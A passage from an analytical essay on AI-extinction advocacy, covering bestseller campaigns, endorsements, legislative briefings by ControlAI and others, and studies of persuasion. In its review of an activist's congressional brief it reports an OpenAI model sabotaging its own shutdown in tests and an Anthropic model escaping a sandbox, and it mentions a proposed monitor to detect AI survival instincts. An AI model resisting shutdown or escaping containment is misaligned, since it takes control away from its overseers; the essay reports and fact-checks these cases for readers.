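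That year the *Times* began to print a dagger beside books with bulk sales. Its editors decide whether to count such orders, according to a statement in Electric Literature's *Are Conservative Titles Using Shady Tricks to Get Onto the Bestseller List?* The article also describes how buyers get around the rule by phoning independent bookshops to find out which ones report to the *Times*, then placing orders there that are big enough to affect the list but too small to look like bulk purchases.

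The *Times* keeps its list of shops secret to make sales figures harder to inflate, and it doesn't tell authors how many copies make a bulk order. Advocates therefore have to guess, and the figures in circulation included 20 and 50 copies. Soares's post at first warned that bulk preorders "don't count, and in fact hurt", but he softened the wording after a supporter who had just ordered ten copies offered to cancel. MIRI explained in *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that orders of five to ten were generally fine, but that buying copies purely to inflate the figures was a bad idea. It asked people not to buy books that would end up in dumpsters or as monitor stands.

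### How the book ranked

The campaign worked, and the book entered the *Times* hardcover nonfiction list at number eight. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025) reproduces that list, dated 5 October. The book reached number seven on the combined print and e-book list, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The Bestseller Observatory's copy has none of the daggers that the *Times* uses to flag bulk orders, perhaps because it leaves them out, so it doesn't show whether the book was flagged.

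The book wasn't among the ten best-selling nonfiction hardcovers that Publishers Weekly (2025) listed for the same week, using sales figures that BookScan collects from shops. But five of those ten were cookbooks, diet books or self-help, which the *Times* ranks separately. Without them, David McCullough's *History Matters* comes fifth, as it did in the *Times*, so the two rankings are easy to reconcile.

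Sales of McCullough's *History Matters* also give a rough ceiling for those of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. BookScan's figures imply that *History Matters* had sold 15,371 copies by the end of its second week, and it outsold their book in the first. Their book therefore sold fewer than 15,371 hardcovers in America in its launch week, and probably a good deal fewer, since that figure covers two weeks of McCullough's sales. This excludes e-books and audiobooks. Before publication, one supporter reported hearing in a question-and-answer session that preorders stood at about 5,000.

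By its third week the book was outside BookScan's top 25, so it sold no more than 3,735 hardcovers that week. Neither MIRI nor the publisher seems to have released a total since then, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold 20,000 copies or 200,000.

### Whether a ranking measures public interest

Some of MIRI's supporters were openly buying the book to help the cause, so the word "bestseller" on its cover is not clear evidence that the public chose it. One supporter, who ordered ten copies, called it the most cost-effective way to help in a long time. Another commenter under Soares's post pointed out that a book could make the bestseller list even if its title put off 99% of people, provided that about 10,000 sales in a week are enough.

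The usual reply is that authors of all kinds do this. In the 1960s, the novelist Jacqueline Susann befriended booksellers, worked out which shops reported to the *Times*, and bought copies of *Valley of the Dolls* there herself, as well as sending her readers to buy it. More recently, the newsletter The Nerd Reich thanked everyone who had preordered its author's book of the same name, which attacks Silicon Valley, after the book entered the hardcover list at number three.

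This is a good defence of MIRI, whose campaign was mild by comparison. MIRI publicly asked people to buy only the copies they would use. But the defence doesn't make the ranking more reliable, because if every author organises supporters, the list partly measures who has the most supporters and who organises them best. Rankings also depend on how the *Times* collects its figures. In a study reported by Slate, the economist Alan Sorensen found 109 hardcover novels that missed the list in 2001 and 2002 despite outselling some that made it.

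Staying on the bestseller list is better evidence of wide interest than appearing on it for one week, because a preorder campaign can get a book onto the list but can't keep it there for months. In the week that Yudkowsky and Soares's book was number eight, Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* was number seven, in its 78th week on the list.

First-week sales still matter because appearing on the bestseller list leads to more sales. McGrath calls the list a self-fulfilling prophecy with a snowball effect. Barnes & Noble advertises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an "instant New York Times bestseller", and some people who buy it for that reason will never have heard of MIRI. For advocates, the purpose of getting onto the list is to reach those buyers.

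### Praise from outside the field

Many people who see a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will first want to know whether its authors are cranks, and praise from well-known outsiders is a quick way to answer that. Soares asked supporters for introductions to their famous friends, ideally by 30 May, so that the publisher could print the endorsements in or on the book.

MIRI sent advance copies of the book mainly to people whose support would be useful, often without knowing what they thought about AI. The responses surprised its staff. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the book clear and compelling. One supporter says it reached Bernanke through the supporter's childhood friend, the son of a prominent economist. The geneticist George Church, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and several former national security officials also praised it.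 Many serving officials and members of Congress declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

Some people who praised the book don't accept its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He thought the proposals for guardrails deserved serious consideration. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that readers don't have to agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions to find it fascinating.

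*Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page of the book's website, includes Shanahan's doubts in full but omits Spaulding's remark about disagreement, keeping only her sentence about how serious the issue is. It also omits Schneier's line that both sceptics and believers need to understand the argument. A reader who sees only the short version would think that Spaulding agrees with the book more than she said she did, though publishers often shorten endorsements and nothing left on the page is false.

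MIRI's supporters disagreed about how much endorsements prove. One compared them to job references, which are useful even though the applicant picks them. Another replied that an applicant can choose from only a few former managers, all of whom know the applicant's work, whereas a publicist can approach hundreds of people who know little about the subject.

The second supporter has the stronger argument. Ten endorsements would be impressive if MIRI had asked 12 people, but not if it had asked 200. Its staff say they didn't send out many copies and heard few negative reactions, but they admit that some of the people who never replied may have disliked the book. The endorsers' expertise also matters. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama White House on nuclear weapons, wrote that the book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. His experience is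 relevant to whether governments could agree on a treaty, but it has little bearing on whether alignment will fail. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who called the book groundbreaking, knows the field, but he had already said publicly that he was worried.

The endorsements are decent evidence that an intelligent outsider can read the book without dismissing it, but very weak evidence that the claim in its title is true. The sceptics' praise may be the most informative, because they had less reason to be generous.

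### Free copies

Advocates also give books away. One supporter offered free copies of McKee's *Uncontrollable*, at first ordering them one at a time on Amazon for anyone who sent him an address. In January 2024 he moved the offer to Impact Books, a service that posts free books on request. He also offered to pay for copies that local groups could hand out, and he asked people to pass the book on after reading it. He thought it was the best introduction available, although he wanted a global moratorium on AGI and McKee stops short of calling for one. He didn't say how many copies he gave away.

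The books also reach readers through reading groups. University groups placed large orders for MacAskill's book in early summer 2022, for use that autumn, and these orders helped persuade the publisher to print enough copies.

Lovely's publisher, OR Books, discounts bulk orders of *Obsolete* by 20% for 5 to 49 copies, 30% for 50 to 99, and 40% for 100 or more. Lovely told supporters that bulk orders are great for distribution but generally don't count towards bestseller rankings. A buyer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between distributing more copies and improving the book's ranking.

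### What a free copy costs per reader

Suppose *Obsolete* has a list price of 20 dollars. At 40% off, each copy costs 12 dollars and a hundred cost 1,200. If a third of recipients read the book, the cost is about 36 dollars per reader.

| Share of copies that someone reads | Readers per 100 copies | Cost per reader |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 10 | $120 |
| One in three | 33 | $36 |
| Two in three | 67 | $18 |

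Only the discount in this example is a real figure. The price is assumed. Yudkowsky and Soares's hardcover costs 30 dollars, which at the same discount would raise the middle figure from 36 dollars to 54. Postage of five dollars a copy would instead raise the 36 dollars to 51. If half the readers would have read the book anyway, the cost of each additional reader doubles to 72 dollars. But if everyone who finishes the book passes it to one more person who reads it, the cost per reader halves to 18.

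The discount also encourages people to order more copies than they need. At 30% off, 86 copies cost 1,204 dollars, so anyone who wants between 86 and 99 pays less by ordering 100. The extra copies are useful only if the buyer gives them away.

The share of copies that people read affects the answer most, and it is probably lower for books that nobody asked for. One commenter under Soares's post said that many of the books think tanks deliver to congressional offices end up in charity shops, and that they owned one with the letter to the congressman still inside. People who request a book from Impact Books, or join a group that meets to discuss it, have at least shown some interest. A donor could cheaply get a much better estimate of the share read by asking a hundred recipients a few months later whether they had read the book.

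## Primers and briefings for legislators

Anyone who wants a law or a treaty has to persuade legislators, and few legislators have time for a 250-page book. Advocates therefore write much shorter texts for them and make most of the argument in person at *briefings*, meetings where they explain the risk to legislators or their staff.

### What legislators lack

Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for something like a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

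Legislators' offices are mainly short of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mostly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. American staff are stretched too. A volunteer who lobbies a House office notes in *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* that a legislative assistant covers so many topics that it is hard to stay up to date on AI.

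Legislators and their staff can lack basic knowledge about AI. An American advocate quoted in García Martínez's later account met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and an office director who wanted something that explained what a data centre is.

Legislators often worry about more immediate risks from AI than extinction. According to a news report on Rep. Min's office website, members of Congress at a meeting on AI raised concerns about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and energy use. One member worried that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let the military use lethal force.

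### How a briefing differs from a book

Yudkowsky and Soares can spend several chapters on an argument before they ask for anything, but García Martínez has 45 minutes, and she starts by saying who is worried rather than explaining their reasons.

She opens by showing the parliamentarian the one-sentence statement from 2023 that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and then the list of people who signed it. The parliamentarian reads down the names, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is there. She then explains how companies develop AI and why that might go wrong. She doesn't start by saying herself that AI poses an extinction risk, because the parliamentarian would ask how, and she has little authority of her own to answer with.

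Citing the signatories of the 2023 statement is a reasonable way to get the attention of a busy person who can't check the technical argument. Most of us choose medical treatment this way. But the statement doesn't give a probability, a date or a policy, and its signatories disagree about all three. Several of them run the companies that ControlAI wants to stop. Their signatures are a good reason to listen to the argument, but the signatures don't support a prohibition.

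A legislator must also be able to repeat the case, because constituents and colleagues will ask about it. García Martínez therefore avoids jargon and relies on short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built", which she takes from the free primer *The Compendium*. She keeps about 80% of her pitch the same across meetings and uses the rest to try out new examples.

The other large difference is the request for action. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up next steps much earlier. McKee also ends his book with actions readers can take, but legislators have more options than most readers, such as questioning a minister or proposing an amendment.

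Her argument for regulation is that AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, and those industries have to meet strict safety standards, so AI should too. Engineers, for example, have to show that a bridge can hold several times its expected load before it opens. She points out that an opponent has to reject one of these two premises, and the first is easier to dispute, since nobody yet knows what the equivalent of a load test would be for a superintelligence. ControlAI sees that as a reason not to build one, but a sceptic could answer that it shows how little AI has in common with those industries.

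### One American brief, claim by claim

The activist Alon Torres wrote *AI Safety Briefing*, last updated in April 2026, to leave in congressional offices. It sums up the case on one page and adds three more pages on AI's growing abilities, its misbehaviour and what Congress should do.

The first page quotes the 2023 statement accurately. It also has six quotations from well-known people. Only two are dated, and one of those, from Elon Musk, is from 2018.

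A busy reader is most likely to remember the 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe". On page 1, Torres attributes this estimate to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, alone, but on page 4 Torres attributes it to "the CEOs building these systems". "Civilizational catastrophe" also covers disasters that fall well short of extinction.

Torres, citing METR, writes that the length of task AI can complete half the time doubles every 3.8 months. This holds up. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, as Torres says, and the brief gives about two hours for OpenAI's o3, released about ten months earlier. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. But METR mainly tests software tasks, and an AI that fails half the time isn't much use. The same page of the brief reports that failure rates halve only every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace,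 an AI that failed at a task one time in five in April 2026 would still fail one time in ten in late 2028 or 2029.

The most alarming claim is the least accurate. Torres writes that OpenAI's most capable model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 tests, "even when explicitly told to allow shutdown". Palisade Research, which ran the tests, got that result without giving the instruction; with it, the number fell to 7. The model was o3, which OpenAI had already replaced by the time Torres updated the brief. The correct figure would still have supported Torres's concern, because even 7 in 100 is worrying when the model has been told to allow shutdown.

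Torres also claims that an Anthropic model escaped from a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computer for testing, but calls it Anthropic's newest AI on page 1 and an earlier version on page 3. Torres introduces page 3 by saying that the systems did everything described there without instruction, but says only that this model published details of its escape "without being asked". A reader can't tell whether the testers had told it to try to escape.

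All of these slips make the danger look greater than the evidence supports. They are also risky for Torres, because a staffer who finds one wrong number may throw away all four pages.

On the last page, Torres asks Congress to support a treaty and to have national security agencies prohibit superintelligence. Torres argues that these agencies have the right incentives because their job is to prevent threats rather than promote an industry. This overlooks how much the military wants powerful AI for itself. As precedents for a treaty, Torres lists the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The last is an awkward precedent for putting inspectors in data centres, as Torres wants, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

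### Seven minutes for the argument

Torres has also written a one-page guide, *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, for the advocate to use during the meeting rather than hand out. It divides half an hour into two minutes for greetings, five on who is concerned, seven on the key concepts, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and the request. The argument that takes up most of McKee's book therefore gets less time than the solutions.

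The guide has short replies to 11 common objections, and some are good. Torres answers the complaint that the danger sounds like science fiction by pointing out that nuclear fission went from a laboratory curiosity to the bombing of Hiroshima in under seven years.

Torres answers "experts disagree" by saying that they disagree only about how soon and how risky, and that "even the floor is 10%". This is wrong. In the latest AI Impacts survey, almost half of the researchers gave a figure below 10%, and some researchers in earlier surveys gave none at all. A well-informed staff member who hears this line from an advocate will probably not take the advocate seriously for the rest of the meeting.

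Another reply addresses the idea that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. García Martínez asks whether boards always prevent harm, and most people see that they don't. Torres adds that OpenAI's board "tried to slow down" and lost within days. That motive is an interpretation, since the board said it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because he hadn't been consistently candid with it.

The guide also calls ControlAI's British briefings "congressional" and says that one in three of the legislators briefed took a public stance. That rate comes from García Martínez's first 70 or so meetings. The later rate is higher, so this time the guide's mistake makes the campaign look worse.

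### A report that asks for nothing

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is an introduction that runs to hundreds of pages, with a summary for policymakers. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated people to advise on it.

The experts describe their disagreements instead of choosing a side. They report that some researchers consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A legislator learns more about expert opinion from that passage than from hearing that the floor is 10%.

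They also do not recommend particular policies. This probably helps governments with very different views accept the same document, but it leaves legislators without advice on what to do next.

Advocates can still use it. García Martínez lists the 2025 edition among several authorities that recognise a risk of losing control. She also quotes a speech in which Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited that edition. Kyle concluded that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs", a conclusion the experts had left to politicians.

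### ControlAI's British campaign

Nearly all the figures for this campaign come from ControlAI or its allies. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. Of the sample, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

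ControlAI asked them all to support a short statement. It reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to medicine and growth, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

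When ControlAI first showed this statement to MPs and staff, the MPs and staff said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. This is some of the best evidence for those who favor bluntness in the dispute over the tone of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though the statement is much milder than the book's title.

García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, since they had to commit before others had. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters. After that, supporters began to introduce colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and meetings became easier to arrange.

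She writes that the message is now "spreading faster and faster". That may be true of speeches and debates, as members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. But the growth in signatures seems to have slowed, from about eight a month in the campaign's first year to about five a month from then until 5 May 2026, when it had 125. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at "more than 125" at the end of July.

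### What its staff say worked

García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but found that emailing everyone worked better. She wrote again, often several times, to those who hadn't replied, and says nobody was angry about it. She ends meetings by asking whether a colleague might be interested. A parliamentarian's party mattered less than she had expected, and less than whether they had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology.

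She says staff are the best people to try a new argument on because they admit when they don't follow it. She also advises advocates to say when a question is outside their expertise, and to accept offers of coffee. She once declined an MP's offer when the queue was long and the meeting had started late. Her colleague accepted, and explained afterwards that people who rush through their talking points look like salesmen.

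In her 2025 account, she recommends three books for advocates, none of them about AI. Ian Dunt's *How Westminster Works and Why It Doesn't* and Besly and Goldsmith's *How Parliament Works* explain the institution, and Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* explains how to be liked. She brings recent newspaper articles to show parliamentarians, who often ask, "Can I keep them?" She hardly uses trade books on AI.

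Most of this advice is sensible, but ControlAI didn't test one approach against another, and its subject was becoming much better known during these months. García Martínez herself gives some of the credit to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

### Whether 125 signatures is a lot

lgonza and a co-author tried to answer this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their assessment isn't independent, as they say themselves. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They conclude that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

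They compare the campaign with eight others in Britain, all fairly successful, and place it at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on whom they count. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which can't pass a law for the whole country. The other 93 divide almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

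| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than Friends of the Earth and the People's Pledge, which both had advantages. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI has achieved a lot for its size, since it had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there, and a subject that was new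 to most MPs.

The start date is uncertain too. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September would lower ControlAI's rate to about 2.3 MPs a month.

### What a signature shows

By 2026, nearly half of the parliamentarians who hadn't signed before meeting ControlAI did so afterwards, up from a third in May 2025. People who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than people who ignore the email, so this rate may not hold for Parliament as a whole.

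Some of the 125 supporters may never have had the argument explained to them. ControlAI reports a little over 160 meetings and a success rate of 48.5%, or about 78 signatures. That leaves about 47 supporters who signed by email or before their meeting began, though the number may be lower because more than one politician can attend a meeting. Even so, a good share of the 125 may have signed because of the names on the 2023 statement or because a colleague had signed.

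A parliamentarian who has read the ControlAI statement closely can still sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone, because its first sentence only reports what other people have said. García Martínez writes that supporters "acknowledged the concern" about extinction, which is fair, but they may not share it.

The statement is also a call for regulation, while ControlAI wants a prohibition. García Martínez says that she raises prohibition once parliamentarians understand the issue better, and some MPs have called for one in debates and articles. But Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of the threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome the recognition and the guardrails but would be unlikely to welcome the investment.

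Votes would be better evidence, but there hadn't been any by May 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to cause widespread harm to human life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons hadn't considered it when lgonza wrote.

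In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions in a vote on a European referendum. ControlAI's supporters haven't yet faced a choice like that, so nobody knows how many would keep their position if it meant defying their party.

Most of those supporters are also outside the government, which decides what goes into most bills. lgonza found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. These meetings suggest whose arguments ministers know best, though they don't prove influence.

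### Canada

ControlAI has used the same method in Canada with one staff member, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau. It says that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators there in just over nine months, including 34 in February 2026, and that it has testified before two committees in each house.

Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, says its work "led to a series of hearings" on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Buteau, Max Tegmark and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. ControlAI may well have got these people invited, but the official record of one hearing, the Canadian House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), describes a broader study of "the challenges posed by artificial intelligence and its regulation" that members had agreed to in September.

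At that meeting, on 1 December, the committee heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. The chair introduced them as executives of Conjecture, a safety research company. Both then disclosed links to ControlAI, which Leahy advised and Alfour had helped found. Leahy asked Canada to declare superintelligence a threat to national security, to start negotiating an international ban and to stop anyone from building it in Canada.

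Leahy told the committee that leading scientists think superintelligence could arrive by 2030 or sooner. Some do, but researchers in the latest survey then available gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

One member, Mr. Hardy, said that earlier witnesses had held very wide-ranging opinions on AI, and asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and other countries didn't. This is probably the most important objection to the proposal, and the chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to answer it. Alfour said that stopping wouldn't hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence. If he is right, no country gains by racing. But a government that thinks it could control one will keep going, so the answer depends on the alignment problem, which can't be explained in 20 seconds.

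Ms. Lapointe told the witnesses that she found their comments "very disturbing" and asked whether countries could avoid the risks by working together. Both witnesses came from the same campaign, so the committee learned little about how many experts agree with them.

### Washington in 2023

An advocate who writes as Orpheus tried something similar in the United States before ControlAI did. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He worked at the Center for AI Safety, but the trip was his own idea. He consulted 10 to 20 specialists first. Several encouraged him, and one prominent person among them told him not to go.

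He expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but they didn't. Many were glad to meet someone who would answer simple questions, such as what a large language model is. Some were already worried, but hardly anyone planned to act. People often told him they were glad somebody else was thinking about the problem.

About one office in ten was considering legislation. Many staff asked whether he had a draft bill, but he didn't. He had a paper of more than 20 pages on how to regulate advanced AI, and halfway through the trip he started bringing a one-page summary instead. He wishes he had brought the summary from the start, along with draft legislation and business cards.

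Orpheus thinks most of the value of the trip's 50 meetings came from about four people who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help with a bill. A few determined people are enough to start a bill, but passing it takes many more. Party leaders and committee chairs hold most of the power in Congress, and the members who are easiest to meet may have the least power.

He also says he rarely emphasised superintelligence or loss of control, and would do so more if he went again. So the friendly reception is weak evidence of how staff would have reacted to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

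ControlAI has since taken the blunter approach to Washington, and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. According to lgonza, only 18 of the people it had met by spring 2026 were members of Congress. The group refuses to support measures that don't address extinction, including the moratoriums on data centres that some participants in October's "Freeze AI" walkouts wanted.

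### The congressman who held up the book

Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from Los Angeles, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it. According to a viewer's rough transcript, he said that AI companies aren't really focused on the issue the book raises, and that the title tells it all. Supporters of the book were delighted, and one called his recommendation a clear success for the plan behind the book.

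The hearing took place no later than 16 January 2026, the publication date of *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey of Congress that Sherman's gesture inspired. Two days earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had held a hearing on AI and China, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). The date fits, but the committee's notice lists only the witnesses, so it doesn't confirm that Sherman made the gesture there.

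Sherman does use the book. He cited its title in a June 2026 speech, which his office published as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026).

He had held this view for 20 years, so Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't have convinced him of it, though it gave him a prop and a good title. In 2005 he told an earlier class at the same university that engineers were about three decades from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. In 2007 he said that engineered intelligence might be a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 2008 he held hearings on whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty could serve as a model for controlling engineered intelligence.

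Sherman doesn't repeat the book's argument very accurately, either. He told the graduates that, according to the book, a self-aware AI would find people "annoying and threatening". Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to be indifferent to people, and their argument doesn't need it to be self-aware. Sherman also said that today's most powerful computers don't seem to care if you unplug them, which is hard to reconcile with the shutdown tests in Torres's brief.

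His remedy also differs from theirs. He thinks a pause is unlikely because people will say China won't stop. He has introduced a bill to fund research on a "small box on top of the big box", a system that would watch an AI for signs of ambition or a survival instinct and prevent them. But he also wants countries to work together to keep control of AI, which is closer to the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

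Sherman is unusual in Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* identifies only about 20 members who take AGI seriously, and some of them worry about losing a race to China and don't mention extinction. Claude, an AI model, collected the quotations and found nothing substantial on AI from 151 members, so the count may miss members who say more in private.

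## Whether introductions change readers' minds

Donors who pay for free copies assume that reading a book changes minds. The best way to check would be to assign some people at random to read the book and others to read something else, then ask both groups about AI a few months later. Random assignment is needed because the readers would otherwise mostly be people who already worried about AI. The comparison group would show how much opinion would have changed anyway, and the delay would show whether the effect lasts.

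Ideally, the comparison group reads a similar text without the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did this with short passages. AI experts read either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, or a *WIRED* article about AI that doesn't discuss AGI or existential risk.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this on a whole book about AI risk, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. A service that mails out free books could send copies right away to a random half of the people who ask, make the other half wait six months, and survey everyone after three months.

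The experiment would need a lot of people, though. If a third of recipients read the book and it persuades 12 percent of those readers to support a ban on superintelligence, support among all recipients rises by only 4 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each half of the experiment. Giving the book to one half would cost about $29,000 at $12 a copy.

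### A whole book, but about food

*Reading a book can change your mind* (Hormes, Rozin and colleagues, 2013) is the closest study of a whole book, though the book is about food rather than AI. In summer 2007 the University of Pennsylvania mailed Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a bestseller about how America produces its food, to about 2,000 new students and asked them to read it. The researchers compared 320 of these students with 274 older students on the same psychology course, almost none of whom had read it. Both groups rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 0 to 10. A year later the researchers surveyed the next class, which included 172 students from the year that had received the book.

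| Statement | Gap between the two groups at first | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, averaged | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| The quality of American food is declining | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| I oppose government subsidies that promote eating corn | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Most of the effect had disappeared after a year. Hormes and colleagues think the two beliefs that partly survived did so because they were new to the students and, unlike buying organic food, didn't require them to change their habits. A reader can also accept that AI could cause extinction without changing their habits, so that belief might last better than the average in the table. A resolution to write to a politician, which McKee asks readers to do, may be less likely to last.

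The comparison wasn't randomized, and older students differ from new ones in other ways. The university also held a lecture and group discussions, so the book may not account for the whole difference. Only 54% of the new students said they had read all or most of the book, even though their university had asked them to. The share would probably be lower among strangers who receive a book from a donor.

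### Articles and videos

Experiments on AI risk use much shorter material. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of such risks, tested seven articles and videos on 350 Americans, 50 per item. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, read or watched their item, and then made the list again.

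After an article in *The Economist*, 52% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher. For two Fox News items, the figure was around 30%. Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI also rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. An earlier round, with 500 American and Dutch participants, produced a similar rise, from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The largest rise, 11 points, followed Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for AI to be shut down. MacAskill suspects that the same article put off a major donor. It could have alarmed most of its readers and still put off the donor.

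The Existential Risk Observatory also found that items tended to work better if they were longer or came from a source that participants trusted. These patterns are tentative because, with 50 people per item, the difference between *The Economist*'s 52% and CNN's 48% is two people.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Participants listed threats to humanity, read that AI is one, and immediately had to list them again, so they could easily guess what answer the researchers hoped for. The researchers also did not check whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

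### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test in which each participant saw either one of ten short arguments that AI is dangerous or a decoy, which had the same introduction but was followed only by the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

The ten real arguments raised people's estimates of extinction or a similar disaster by about 1.3 points on average, far less than the Observatory's articles and videos had. Across the whole survey, 65% of participants gave the same answer as before, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The music argument did worse than most at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so it may mean very little when people call an argument compelling.

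The argument from expert opinion did worst. This casts doubt on García Martínez's choice to open her briefings with a list of eminent people. A commenter on the post suggested that the experts' figure of 5% may have reassured participants, whose own average had started at 24%. García Martínez shows names without a number, which might avoid the problem.

In a poll by AI Impacts, arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as events moving too fast, did better than arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent. If that result holds up, McKee's account of people gradually coming to depend on AI may be a better opening than a robot guarding its off switch. But only about 45 people saw each argument, and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy".

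In the first version of the survey, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. This accidental result is the most useful one, because a book's readers also come across objections, from reviewers and friends if not from the book itself. An experiment that presents only one side probably exaggerates how much a text would change opinion outside the survey.

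### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

The best experiments on the subject address the narrower question of whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, each with a short introduction. A comparison group saw no headlines.

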